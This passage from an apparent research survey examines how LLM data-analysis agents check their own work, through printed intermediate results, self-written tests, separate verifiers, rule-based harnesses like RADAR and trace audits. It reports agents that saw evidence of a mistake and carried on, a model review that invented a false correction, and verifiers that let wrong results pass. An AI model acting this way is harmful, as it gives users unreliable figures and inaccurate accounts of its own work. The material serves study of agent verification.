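A bigger difference is where the mistakes come from. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced 95 failed runs by teams of agents to the earliest mistake that led to the failure. Forty began with a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information, 25 with something an agent made up, and only eight with a fault in a tool or an outside system. Most of these runs were question-answering tasks, where messy data may matter less than it does in a company's files. But Yan and colleagues'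 audit of data analysis also found that agents most often went wrong in choosing what to include. Ambig-DS tests what agents do when they have to make such a choice, so it is probably closer to the usual problem than tests that use a broken data service.

The agents reacted similarly, however. In 68 of the 95 runs, the transcript contained evidence of the mistake before the run failed. Agents acted on it in seven runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19, much as agents did after a warning in AgentOrchBench. A language model assigned these labels, and Wang and colleagues have no measure of how far human readers would agree with them. They also studied only failed runs, which excludes any that an agent rescued by acting on such evidence.

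## Printing intermediate results and the agent's own checks

Agents often continue after a warning, but the shop's agent received none. Its script printed five rows and five sums, and none of them looked wrong. An agent works only from what its code prints, so what it chooses to print largely determines which mistakes it can notice.

### What each print can show

Four more lines after the join would have given the shop's agent something to compare:

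```python
print(customers["customer_id"].duplicated().sum())
print(len(orders), len(df))
print(orders["amount"].sum(), df["amount"].sum())
print(df.groupby("region")["amount"].sum().sum())
```

```
40
1000 1060
50000 53000
53000
```

The 40 is the number of repeated customer numbers, which caused the error. The row counts show that the join added 60 rows, and the two totals show that it added $3,000. But the last line adds up the regional figures from the joined table and gives $53,000 again, which seems to confirm the wrong answer. Any other calculation from that table alone would also seem to confirm it.

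Adding up the regions does catch a different error. If some orders had no region, pandas would leave them out of the regional figures but keep them in the total, so the two numbers would differ. Every common print has gaps of this sort:

| Print | What it can show at the shop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| First five rows | Column names and how the values look | Anything further down, such as most repeated orders |
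| Row counts before and after a join | The join added 60 rows | Orders without a region, or gains and losses that cancel out |
| Number of repeated customer numbers | 40 customers have two rows | Which of the two rows is right |
| Every distinct region, with counts | "north" next to "North", or a region called "Test" | A customer in the wrong region |
| Share of blanks in each column | Orders without an amount | Codes for missing values, such as −999 |
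| Smallest and largest amount | −999, or 5000 for an order in cents | Repeated rows, and wrong amounts of a normal size |
| Total compared with the bank's records | Revenue is $3,000 too high | The cause, and errors in the regional split |

Even the row count can look right by accident. Suppose the agent's join drops 60 orders that have no matching customer and repeats 60 others. The table still has 1,000 rows and the total is still $50,000, but the regional figures are wrong. Counting the distinct order numbers would reveal the problem, because only 940 remain.

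Two small files in Rosidi's *I Asked ChatGPT to Analyze 3 Datasets* (2026) show why the less common prints are useful. One lists 40 orders, 18 of which never shipped, so an average delivery time covers at most 22 orders. This is clear from a count of blanks but not from the average alone. The other file should have one sales figure per region and year, but it has four rows for one region in 2012, with three different values. Deleting exact duplicates would still leave three conflicting values, and nothing in the file shows which is right.

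A print becomes a check only when someone compares it with an expected value. The number 1,060 looks fine to a reader who doesn't know that it should be 1,000. An assertion builds the comparison into the code:

```python
assert len(df) == len(orders)
```

If the two counts differ, the script stops with an error. But someone has to think of the right comparison first, and an agent that never considers repeated customers has no reason to write this check.

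### Why a preview cannot rule anything out

A value missing from a preview may be in one of the rows that the preview left out. Suppose ten of the shop's 1,000 orders have an amount of −999, and the agent looks at n rows chosen at random. Each of the ten has a chance of n/1,000 of being among them, so the chance of seeing none is about

(1 − n/1,000)¹⁰.

If ten of a column's 1,000 rows contain a particular value, an agent that prints five rows at random will miss all ten 95 per cent of the time. An agent that prints 100 rows will still miss them 35 per cent of the time. If it checks all 1,000 rows, it can't miss them, so a value's absence from a complete list proves that no row contains it.

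Real previews are usually worse than this formula suggests, because agents print the first rows rather than random ones. If the shop's file is in date order, the first hundred rows may all come from January and miss a fault that began in June. *PrepBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a table that starts with dates like 2024/02/14 but has "February 15 2024" in row 10,000. The paper reports irregular data in 112 of 306 data preparation tasks. About a third of those 112 mixed formats for the same kind of data, and about a third recorded missing values in more than one way.

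A complete list has to be complete when it reaches the agent. Pandas replaces the middle of a long printout with dots, and the harness may cut the output again. Some prompts also ask for only part of the list. The profiling prompt in *ProfiliTable* (2026), a system for processing tables, asks for every distinct value if there are few (for example, fewer than 20) and otherwise for a sample of five to ten. That keeps the output short, but for a column with 200 countries the agent is back to a partial preview. If it needs to know about one particular value, it can count the matching rows instead:

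```python
print((orders["amount"] == -999).sum())
```

This covers every row and prints a single number. However, a result of zero proves only that no row has exactly that value. The file may still use −1 or a blank for other missing amounts.

### How much looking at the data helps

Coding agents rarely fail to look at the data. When Gunsilius and colleagues had agents repeat an analysis, 94 per cent of them inspected the data in the first tenth of their steps, and the other 6 per cent spent those steps setting up their software. The prompt partly encouraged inspection, so agents with a different prompt may do less of it. It matters more, though, whether inspecting the data improves the answers.

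The largest measured effect comes from *DS-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), which presents the agent that Yan and colleagues later audited. Before it plans an analysis, DS-STAR writes and runs a script for each file that prints a description, such as the column names and data types. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, removing these descriptions lowered the agent's accuracy from 45.2 to 27.0 per cent on DABStep's hard questions and from 87.5 to 75.0 per cent on the easy ones.

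This is good evidence that an agent needs to know what is in its files, but weaker evidence that printing results after each step helps. An agent that doesn't know the column names can hardly write working code. The descriptions also come before the analysis, so they can't show how a join changed the data. In Yan and colleagues' audit, DS-STAR had these descriptions and still made many silent errors.

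Xu and colleagues tested something closer to a proper check of the data. They gave ten models clear instructions and a small sample of each table. The models either wrote their code straight away or could first write a script that scanned the full tables for irregular values. GPT-5.1-Codex gained 10 percentage points from the scan, reaching 85.3 per cent. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 4 points, but that is only about 12 tasks and could be due to chance. Several models changed little, while Devstral 2 and GPT-4o did worse.

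The scan helped most consistently with faulty column headers, which are easy to fix once found. With other irregularities, weaker models sometimes misinterpreted the scan's results and cleaned the data too aggressively. In the shop's data, for example, a model might mistake a few very large orders for errors and delete them.

Clear instructions mattered far more than the scan. GPT-5.1-Codex's accuracy was 56 points lower with the original requests, which often left details open, than with clear instructions. Printing the shop's files will not show the agent whether the manager wants refunds included in the revenue figure.

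When Ma and colleagues removed both the hints and the database descriptions, agents made three to nine more tool calls per run, but pass@1 changed by at most five points. The agents apparently recovered most of the missing information by querying the databases themselves.

Inspecting the data more doesn't reliably lead to better answers. Across the 16 agents in *DataClawEval* (2026), a data engineering benchmark, the number of tool calls was almost unrelated to the score. *DataClawBench* (2026) similarly found that the length of an agent's exploration only weakly predicted its progress in financial analysis. In *Sophrosyne* (2026), database agents inspected tables up to 65 per cent more often than the correct query required, and the excess contributed to wrong queries. Comparisons between agents don't show how extra checks would affect any one agent, because an agent that is struggling will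 also make more calls. But they suggest that a long transcript isn't a reliable sign that an agent worked carefully.

Looking at the right things probably matters more. *From Question-First to Analyst-First* (2026) describes a company analytics system in which an ordinary program reviews the agent's profile of each table. If the agent has skipped a column, or hasn't worked out what one row stands for and which column identifies it, the program reports what is missing and has the agent fill it in. In the shop's customer file, the customer number doesn't uniquely identify a row, and a review like this would require the agent to check whether it does.

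No study seems to have isolated the effect of printing intermediate results in data analysis. Such a study would give the same agent the same questions with and without printed row counts, missing-value rates and similar results, and change nothing else. The existing experiments change the information the agent is given before it starts, or remove whole parts of the system. For example, *DatawiseAgent* (2025) reports that a data science agent did worse without parts such as its planning stage, but this is little evidence about the effect of printing.

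### Whether models can correct themselves

The most direct test of printing used programming problems, and it is part of an older dispute about whether a language model can correct its own mistakes. Luo and colleagues trace the early work to two methods from 2023, Self-Refine and Reflexion, in which a model criticises its own answer and then revises it. In 2024, Huang and colleagues argued the opposite view in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. Wang and colleagues cite that paper among the evidence that a verifier adds little when it has the same information as the original worker.

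Whether the model gets new evidence before it revises explains much of the disagreement. If the shop's agent rereads its script, the script looks correct under the original assumption that each customer has one row. If the agent prints the row counts, they contradict that assumption. Other methods from the same period, CRITIC and Self-Debugging, therefore based the revision on output from tools or from running the code.

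Hu, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Print Debugging to Improve Code Generation in Large Language Models*, compared several amounts of evidence. GPT-4 wrote programs for problems from Leetcode, a website for programming practice, and tried to repair the ones that failed a test. These were its results on 39 problems of medium difficulty:

| What GPT-4 had for the repair | Problems solved |
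|---|---|
| No repair attempt | 15% |
| A message that the program was wrong | 21% |
| The failed test, with the expected answer | 26% |
| The failed test and its own line-by-line explanation of the code | 23% |
| The failed test and the output of print statements it had added | 41% |

In the last condition, GPT-4 added two or three print statements to the faulty program, ran it on the failed test, and looked for where the printed values differed from what the test required. It also had to explain the failed test step by step, so the result doesn't show the effect of printing alone. With the explanation but no prints, GPT-4 solved 36 per cent of the problems, so the prints added about five percentage points, or two problems out of 39.

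Printing made no difference on the hard problems, where GPT-4 solved 5 per cent under every condition. In most of those cases it had misunderstood the problem or couldn't find a suitable algorithm, and looking at intermediate values doesn't help with that. GPT-4 could also see the expected answer, but a data analyst usually can't, and the shop's agent isn't told that the answer should be $50,000.

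In a small demonstration from September 2026, Rosidi asked GPT-5.6 Terra, a recent model, business questions about three small files, then told it to verify all its answers because the numbers were going to executives. One review corrected a row count but approved a conclusion that was backwards. Another made up a correction that turned a right answer into a wrong one. Three files are too few to estimate an error rate, but the demonstration shows that asking for a review can introduce errors as well as fix them.

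A review can also miss some mistakes because the calculation itself is correct. When asked for the average delivery time, the model measured from shipping to delivery and got 2.6 days, but Rosidi wanted the time from order to delivery, which was 6.09 days. Rerunning the code would not reveal the mistake, because it would give 2.6 days again.

New evidence helps more when the agent can get it easily. In *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026), agents from three model families carried out tasks that involved changing records in outside systems. Sometimes the system wrongly reported that a change had gone through. When the agents could check the actual state afterwards, their false claims about the outcome fell by 27.8 percentage points on average, though the benefit varied a great deal between models.

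### Tests that agents write themselves

Besides printing values, coding agents write test files, as programmers do. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined this habit in six models that each tried to fix the same 500 software bugs. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4 per cent of the bugs and fixed 71.8 per cent, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6 per cent and fixed 63.4 per cent.

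GPT-5.2 may simply be the better model, so Chen and colleagues also changed the instructions. They asked two models to write test files and told two others not to:

| Model | Instruction | Bugs fixed before | Bugs fixed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 317 | 304 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Don't write tests | 300 | 291 |

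None of the differences was statistically significant. The tests may still have helped, since the results for Kimi are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 1.2. An agent without new test files could still run the project's existing tests or check something with a short command. But the extra files evidently did little to raise the success rate, and Kimi used 49 per cent less input text without them.

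The contents of the test files may be part of the reason. Among the five models that wrote enough test files to compare, print statements far outnumbered assertions. For the bugs it fixed, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 20 prints and five assertions. Between 70 and 78 per cent of each model's prints showed a value, such as the result of a function. Only 3 to 7 per cent showed a length, shape or count, the kind that would have exposed the shop's error. Counts may matter less when fixing software, so data analysis agents could well print them more often.

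Self-written tests might also be more useful in data analysis, because there are usually no existing tests. However, a test can miss an error if it relies on the same wrong assumption as the code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, point out that when one model writes both the code and the tests, developers are assuming that the tests are an independent check. If the shop's agent tested its join on a made-up file with one row per customer, the test would pass even if the real file had several rows per customer.

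### How often agents catch their own mistakes

To find out how well self-verification works, researchers need to know whether the answer was right at the moment the agent checked it. The final result doesn't show this, because the agent may have changed its answer since. Luo and colleagues solved the problem by replaying runs. They tested ten models on 89 command-line tasks, three times each, and analysed the 2,669 available transcripts in three steps:

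1. Three language models read each transcript and marked the earliest point at which the agent had a complete solution, meaning one it could have submitted. They also recorded whether the agent then checked it, and whether that first round of checks exposed an error.
2. A program started the task again in a fresh environment and repeated the agent's recorded commands up to that point.
3. The benchmark's official grader scored the reconstructed solution.

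In one task, the agent had to complete a proof that n + m = m + n in the proof checker Coq. It wrote a full proof, which counted as its first solution and which the grader, hidden from the agent, marked as wrong. The agent then ran Coq, got an error about one step, rewrote that step and ran Coq again without an error. Luo and colleagues recorded this as a wrong solution that the agent caught and repaired.

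Agents checked their first complete solution in 99.5 per cent of cases, although the harness didn't tell them to. The checks exposed 61.4 per cent of the wrong solutions, and agents repaired 49.4 per cent of those. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.7 per cent of the time, but only 51.5 per cent of the solutions that passed were right.

The averages hide large differences between models:

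| Model | First solution right | Wrong solutions caught | Caught errors repaired | Passed solutions that were right | Final solution right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 24% | 30% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 49% | 68% | 56% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 71% | 67% | 78% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 75% | 64% | 79% |
| Average of all ten | 32% | 61% | 49% | 52% | 57% |

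The small model Qwen3.5-9B caught a larger share of its own wrong solutions than GPT-5.5 did, but probably not because it is a better checker. Strong models tend to make fewer obvious mistakes, such as writing a program that won't run, so the mistakes left in their work are usually harder to find. The strong models were much better at repairing mistakes, which explains most of their lead in the final column.

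The 52 per cent covers only the first round of checks, and agents often checked again. GPT-5.5 got about 51 of every 100 first solutions wrong. Its first checks exposed about 25 of these, and it repaired 19, which would raise the number of right solutions from 49 to 68. It finished with 79. Most of the remaining gain presumably came from errors that it missed at first and found later. A solution that has passed one round of checks is therefore less reliable than the agent's final answer.

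Luo and colleagues also counted an error as caught if a command's output visibly contradicted the task, even when the agent overlooked it. Agents may therefore have noticed fewer than 61 per cent of errors, and in some of the failed repairs the agent may never have attempted one. On 20 transcripts that people had reviewed, the three judge models were completely right about both the solution and the check in 77 to 87 per cent of cases.

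Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed multi-agent runs and found another reason that repairs fail. In 34 of the runs, agents responded to a sign of trouble, usually by retrying or changing the plan, but none of the responses fully removed the original mistake. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind the previous one. The sample would leave out most successful repairs because it contains only failed runs, so it can't show how often repairs fail. In the shop example, an agent that noticed the high total might look for unusually large orders while still assuming that the join was correct.

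The 89 tasks were general command-line work, so applying these rates to data analysis is an inference. The catch rate could easily be lower in data analysis, because pandas can run a faulty join without raising an error, whereas Coq rejected the faulty proof with a message that identified the line. The shop's agent would have to come up with the right comparison itself to reveal the error.

### Training on another model's checks

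Luo and colleagues also tried to teach smaller models to check their work better. The usual method trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate a stronger model, the teacher, completing whole tasks. These demonstrations show how to check and repair the teacher's solutions, but the student makes different mistakes.

In their alternative, the student works on a task until it has a complete solution. The teacher, GLM-5.2, then takes over with an instruction to check the solution, repair any errors and check again. Luo and colleagues kept only the runs that ended with a correct answer and removed the instruction from the text. They then trained the student to imitate only the teacher's part. Both methods used the same tasks, about 7,500 for each student.

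| Student | Test | Before training | Trained on whole runs | Trained on checks and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Command-line tasks | 27% | 28% | 36% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Command-line tasks | 46% | 55% | 63% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Command-line tasks | 38% | 45% | 50% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Software bugs | 62% | 36% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Software bugs | 71% | 64% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Software bugs | 66% | 53% | 70% |

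All three student models improved more on the command-line tasks when they learned only from the checks and repairs than when they imitated whole runs. The difference was even larger on fixing software bugs, which was not part of the training. Imitating whole runs made all three models worse at it, while learning only from the checks and repairs made two better and one slightly worse.

Better checking accounts for only part of the gain. On average, the students' first solutions became 5.5 percentage points more accurate, even though the training never covered that stage. The improvement from first to final solution grew by another 7.2 points, which reflects both catching errors and repairing them.

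A further test with Qwen3.5-9B supports the idea that a student learns most from its own mistakes. The trained model solved 33 per cent of the tasks when the teacher took over from the student's solutions, and 29 per cent when the teacher took over from its own. With 89 tasks and three runs, the four-point gap is suggestive but not conclusive.

The method would be harder to apply to data analysis because it needs a grader to identify which repaired answers are right. Command-line tasks come with a grader, but for questions like the one about the shop's revenue, someone would first have to work out the correct answer. A training set of similar size would need thousands of these answers.

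## Separate verifiers and automatic checks

An agent that checks its own work often relies on the same assumption that caused its mistake, so developers have moved some of the checking to verifiers, which are separate models or programs that judge the agent's steps or answer. Some verifiers only read the agent's work, some run their own code on the data, and some apply fixed rules to each operation before it runs.

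### A model that judges each plan

DS-STAR, the agent that Nam and colleagues built, extends its analysis one step at a time until a verifier approves it. A round works like this:

1. A planner model proposes the next step, such as loading the order file.
2. A coder model turns the plan so far into a script, and the harness runs it.
3. The verifier reads the question, the plan, the script and its output, and answers "sufficient" or "insufficient".
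4. If the answer is "insufficient", a router model decides whether the plan is merely unfinished or contains a wrong step. DS-STAR then either adds a step or deletes the wrong one, along with everything after it, and plans again from there.

Nam and colleagues chose deletion because corrected steps tended to become too complicated, and the router often flagged them again. The loop ends when the verifier approves the plan or after 20 rounds. If the loop reaches the limit, DS-STAR still answers using the unapproved plan.

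They tested several versions on DABStep, with Gemini 2.5 Pro in every role unless stated:

| Version | Easy questions right | Hard questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 87.5% | 45.2% |
| Verifier sees only the question and the plan | 83.3% | 43.9% |
| Verifier is a small model, Llama 3.1 8B | 83.3% | 42.6% |
| Router can only add steps | 79.2% | 40.0% |
| No verifier | 83.3% | 34.7% |

The version without a verifier scored about 11 points lower on the hard questions. But it also wrote its whole plan at once and accepted any script that ran, so some of the drop may come from the lack of step-by-step planning. When the verifier couldn't see the script or its output, the agent answered only five fewer of the 378 hard questions correctly. The verifier therefore seems to help mainly by detecting incomplete plans, and much less by detecting wrong results.

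This would explain why DS-STAR still made so many silent errors in the audit by Yan and colleagues. In the shop example, the plan was to load both files, join them on the customer number and add up the amounts, in total and by region. The plan sounds complete, and the output contains every figure the manager asked for. The verifier would get only the same five rows as the agent, with four regional sums and their total.

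Stopping at the first approval also gives wrong results several chances to pass. Suppose a verifier catches 60 per cent of wrong results, independently each time, and the agent keeps producing wrong ones. The verifier would reject five in a row only about 8 per cent of the time (0.6⁵), so a wrong result would pass within five rounds about 92 per cent of the time. DS-STAR needed 5.6 rounds on average for the hard questions, although many of its early rejections were presumably of plans that were unfinished rather than wrong.

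### A verifier that runs its own code

Another kind of verifier, a process reward model, scores every step of a run. Researchers often use one to choose between several attempts at the same question. For example, the agent makes 16 runs, and the answer comes from the run with the highest combined score.

Qiu and colleagues tried three existing models of this kind on a subset of DABStep. Using one of them, ThinkPRM, to choose from 16 runs raised accuracy from 33 to 40 per cent, but none of the three did better than taking the most common answer.

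One reason is that these models only read the code and its output. For example, the verifier marked the road map with the missing risk zone as correct. It could only have seen that the zone was missing by opening the image.

The models also gave low scores to mistakes that helped the agent learn about its data. One agent guessed that a column was called `dataset`, got a `KeyError`, and could then look up the right name. The shop's agent did the same with `cust_id`. Qiu and colleagues collected steps like these from runs that ended with the right answer, and the existing models often scored them as if they were fatal. A run with a harmless crash could therefore score lower than a run with a silent error.

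Their own verifier, DataPRM, is a small model with 4 billion parameters. Before it scores a step, it can write and run code on the agent's files, look at the result and run more code. It can also put questions about images and long documents to other models. It then gives one of three scores:

- 1 for a sound step
- 0.5 for a mistake that the agent can correct, such as a wrong column name
- 0 for a mistake that the run can't recover from

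DataPRM could find the 60 extra rows in the shop's data by counting rows before and after the join. But like the agent, it would have to come up with that check itself.

To train DataPRM, Qiu and colleagues had a large model attempt each question four times and kept the questions on which the answers disagreed. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored the individual steps, which produced more than 7,000 training examples. A manual check of 100 labels found 86 correct, so DataPRM was probably trained on a fair number of wrong labels.

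These are the results on all 450 DABStep questions, with the same agent producing the runs each time:

| How the answer was chosen | From 4 runs | From 16 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, an existing step-scorer | 30.2% | 29.1% |
| GenPRM, an existing step-scorer | 32.7% | 34.2% |
| Most common answer | 34.7% | 38.0% |
| Scores from the agent's own model | 35.6% | 39.8% |
| DataPRM variant that only reads | 33.8% | 38.9% |
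| DataPRM variant that runs code but has no middle score | 36.7% | 39.8% |
| DataPRM | 37.1% | 40.9% |

Access to the data added 2.9 points when there were four runs to choose from, but only 0.9 points (four questions) when there were 16. The variant that only reads still did much better than the existing step-scorers, so most of DataPRM's lead over them seems to come from adapting the verifier to data analysis, and a smaller part from running code.

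With 16 runs, DataPRM beat choosing the most common answer by 13 questions and the agent's own model by five. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific tasks, it beat choosing the most common answer by two tasks out of 78. These gains are modest. A verifier used this way can only choose among the runs it receives, so if all 16 count cancelled orders as revenue, DataPRM can't supply the right figure.

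### Rules that check each operation

RADAR, the harness that Yan and colleagues built, puts some of the checks into ordinary program rules. It first profiles the files and records how much of each one it has inspected. The agent then works through eight types of operation. For example, Probe inspects columns, Query runs a database query in the language SQL, and Answer submits the result. In a Query, the agent has to name the input tables and the output. In simplified form, the shop's analysis might look like this:

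```
Query
  inputs: orders, customers
  sql:    SELECT region, SUM(amount)
          FROM orders JOIN customers USING (customer_id)
          GROUP BY region
  output: revenue_by_region
```

RADAR stores this request with the columns and row count of the result. When a later operation uses `revenue_by_region`, the harness can look up the information it has stored about that table.

Before a Query runs, RADAR goes through its rules. It skips any rule that doesn't cover the form of the query or lacks the evidence it needs. For a filter such as `region = 'Northern'`, the evidence is a complete list of the column's values. Let d be the number of distinct values in the column, leaving out blanks, and L the list that Probe returned. RADAR treats the list as complete only if

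0 < d ≤ τ and |L| = |set(L)| = d,

where τ is the largest number of values that Probe will list in full. The second condition means that L contains d entries with no repeats. If the complete list is North, South, East and West, RADAR rejects the filter and shows the agent the four values. If the agent has seen only a preview, the query goes ahead.

Another rule blocks joins that don't specify which rows belong together. In the audit, one agent combined two top-five rankings this way and got 25 rows. On the same task, RADAR rejected the query before it ran because both tables were recorded as having several rows and the query had no condition for pairing them. The agent then paired the entries by rank. An agent that wants every combination can say so explicitly.

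RADAR also rejects column names that don't exist in any of the inputs and checks that the final answer has the declared type. If a filter or join returns no rows, RADAR adds information about the values and join keys and leaves the decision to the agent, because an empty result can be right.

None of these rules would stop the shop's join, which has a pairing condition, the customer number. The row counts might not reveal the error either. The query above joins and adds up in one operation, so RADAR would record a result with four rows, one per region. The agent would see the 1,060 rows only if it saved the joined table as a separate result.

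Still, RADAR made fewer errors than DS-STAR when both used the same model. Over 1,054 tasks from KramaBench, DA-Code and DABStep, RADAR had 289 silent errors and 24 non-deliveries, compared with 405 and 84 for DS-STAR. Yan and colleagues then removed one part of RADAR at a time. Silent errors rose to 377 without the runtime checks. They rose to 409, slightly more than DS-STAR's total, without the initial exploration, when the agent started with only basic information about the files. The initial exploration therefore mattered at least as much as the runtime checks. Removing the runtime checks also removed RADAR's feedback and automatic repairs, so the experiment doesn't show how many errors the rejections alone prevented.

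### Why rules can't settle what the question meant

Most of the improvement came from a drop in transformation errors, such as faulty joins, from 12.4 to 3.7 per cent of delivered answers, or from roughly 120 to 38. Errors of scope or selection barely changed, from roughly 170 to 160.

A rule can compare an operation with the data, but the data often doesn't show which scope is right. Suppose the shop's order file has a status column with the values "paid" and "cancelled". One query adds up all the orders and another only the paid ones. Both use columns and values that exist in the file, so both pass every rule. The right query depends on what the manager means by revenue.

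Zhou and colleagues list missing clarification as one of four open problems that let silent failures persist even when every component works correctly. The shop can solve part of the problem by writing down that revenue excludes cancelled orders. A program could then reject any revenue query without that filter. But someone has to choose that definition first, and the next question may use another word that nobody has defined.

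### Auditing the computation behind an answer

A trace audit checks whether an agent's computation matches the request, even if the answer is right. For example, the shop's faulty join gave the right average order value but would give a wrong total the next day.

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, set out seven requirements for the recorded computation:

- It states the choices that the answer depends on.
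- It contains a query or program that someone can run.
- It uses only tables and columns that exist.
- It carries out the operations that the user asked for.
- It gives the same result when repeated on the same data.
- It leads to the answer that the agent reported.
- It is open to inspection by a reviewer.

An agent can make its query easier to check by first writing an execution contract, a short structured record of the tables, join key, filters, grouping and formula it intends to use. If the contract excludes trial accounts and the query includes them, a program can find the mismatch before anyone sees the answer. But if the agent overlooks the need to exclude cancelled orders, that filter will be missing from both the contract and the query, and the program won't detect the error.

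Dutta and Moharir tested the audit on 100 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered each one under three prompts, and 66 of the 300 answers were right. The checker compared each query with the benchmark's reference query and failed 35 of those 66. The failure rate for right answers ranged from 46 to 59 per cent across the prompts, but these rates are very uncertain because each is based on only 20 to 24 answers. The checker also fails some valid queries because it can't always detect that two differently written queries are equivalent.

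In the same counts, passing the audit was little evidence that an answer was right. The audit passed 91 of the 183 queries that ran and gave a wrong answer (50 per cent) and 31 of the 66 that gave a right one (47 per cent). Errors in the benchmark, which by one estimate affect more than half of its items, may be part of the reason. In ordinary use there is no reference query, so an auditor has to work from the request and the contract.

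### Tracing each number to its source

Even after a sound analysis, an agent can copy the wrong number into its report. Several recent systems therefore link each reported number to the file or code it came from.

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) moves this check into the software that displays the answer. The model attaches the identifier of a data record to each number it writes. The display software looks up the record and marks the number as verified if the two match under a stated rule, such as exact equality or rounding to one decimal place. Numbers without an identifier get no mark, even if they are right. The model can't fake a mark by writing "verified", because only the display software can add one.

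Most existing reports have no such identifiers. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) built a checker that searches an agent's result files for each number in a research paper the agent wrote. Finding the same value somewhere in those files isn't enough to show that a number is supported. That test alone accepted 87 to 95 per cent of the unsupported numbers, because most of them were real results that belonged to a different experiment or measure.

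The checker therefore also compares the words around the number in the paper, C, with the labels attached to the matching value in the file, E:

score = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

The score is higher when the two share more words, and lower when the label contains many unrelated words. One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The files contained 0.87487 under the label `half_chain_entropy_bits`, which scored 0.38, above the threshold of 0.12. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the checker did not accept any of the matches because the best one, a configuration setting, scored 0.11.

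To guard against coincidence, the checker repeats the search with up to ten slightly different numbers. For 0.4583, these run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The checker accepts the original number only if it scores higher than all of them.

Human readers confirmed 78 of the 85 numbers that the checker accepted. But the checker accepted only about a quarter of all the numbers, and most of the others could also be traced to a proper source. A rejected number therefore isn't necessarily wrong, but it does need a closer look.

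Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence as the human readers. It recognised 95 per cent of the traceable numbers but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted seven. Among the numbers set aside for testing, the model and the checker both accepted 52, of which 51 were traceable. The researchers recommend letting the checker accept what it can and using a model to sort the rest for human review.

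A simpler approach is to avoid retyping numbers. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a statistical paper, uses a script to print its empirical results from the result files, and a table gives the source field and rounding rule for each number. *AgentCount* (2026), a system that counts bacterial colonies in photographs, passes the computed statistics to a writing model and instructs it to quote them, which is a weaker safeguard because the model can still miscopy a number. An extended version of DS-STAR writes reports that cite the smaller questions behind each statement, and a reader can rerun the code for each question.

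All of these methods would accept the shop's incorrect $53,000 total if the agent had saved it to a file, because the figure in the report would match the one in the file.

### Costs, false alarms and shared blind spots

A model that checks another model adds time and expense. On ten DABStep tasks, DS-STAR averaged $0.23 and 176 seconds per task, compared with $0.09 and 73 seconds for a simple agent without a verifier. DataPRM needed about 21,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) and 25 seconds per check, or 3.3 seconds when many checks ran in parallel. The user also has to pay for the four to 16 runs that DataPRM chooses from.

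RADAR was cheaper and faster than DS-STAR, the system it improved on. Running all 104 KramaBench tasks cost $1.16 with RADAR, averaging 89 seconds per task, compared with $3.47 and 307 seconds with DS-STAR. Some of the saving probably comes from applying a fixed rule, which doesn't require calling a model.

Every check also blocks some correct work. If the manager asks how many orders came from Wales and there were none, the correct answer is zero, but RADAR would reject a filter for "Wales" because the value isn't in the complete list. The agent could still work out the answer from the list, so this false alarm would only add a step, whereas users sometimes lost a correct answer when SilentGuard withheld counts. Yan and colleagues don't report how often RADAR rejects valid operations. On the 72 easy DABStep questions, RADAR got about four fewer right than DS-STAR, which could be due to false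 alarms or to chance.

A verifier built on the same model as the agent is likely to misread the same questions. In DS-STAR's main tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the plan and judged it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite research in which a different model found errors that a reviewer using the same model missed, although the reviewer's ability mattered as much as its independence. A different but weaker model is therefore not clearly better, and DS-STAR did slightly worse with Llama as its verifier.

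Judges can also disagree about what counts as a failure. Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied papers whose research integrity GPT-6 Astra had judged, and they had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of them again in a different harness. GPT-6 Astra passed six and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12. Nobody has established which was closer to an expert's view. Rerunning either judge would not have revealed the disagreement, because each gave nearly the same verdicts every time.

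## Repeated runs of the same analysis

One way to check an agent is to give it the same files and question again. If the shop's agent reports revenue of $50,000 on one run and $53,000 on the next, at least one of the figures is wrong. But two runs can also disagree without a mistake in either. If the manager asks whether free delivery, introduced in July, made customers spend more, one run might compare July to December with the six months before, while another compares it with the same months a year earlier, and they might reach opposite conclusions. A better model should reduce disagreement about revenue, but not necessarily about free delivery.

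### When there is one right answer

Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, asked six models to write a script analysing 3,718 public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The script had to combine 12 yearly files, mark repeat appointments, calculate each government body's yearly reappointment rate, and test whether this rate varied with the number of appointments. Cui and Alexander tried two prompt styles and four settings of temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less likely next word. Each model made ten attempts at each combination of prompt style and temperature, for a total of 480.

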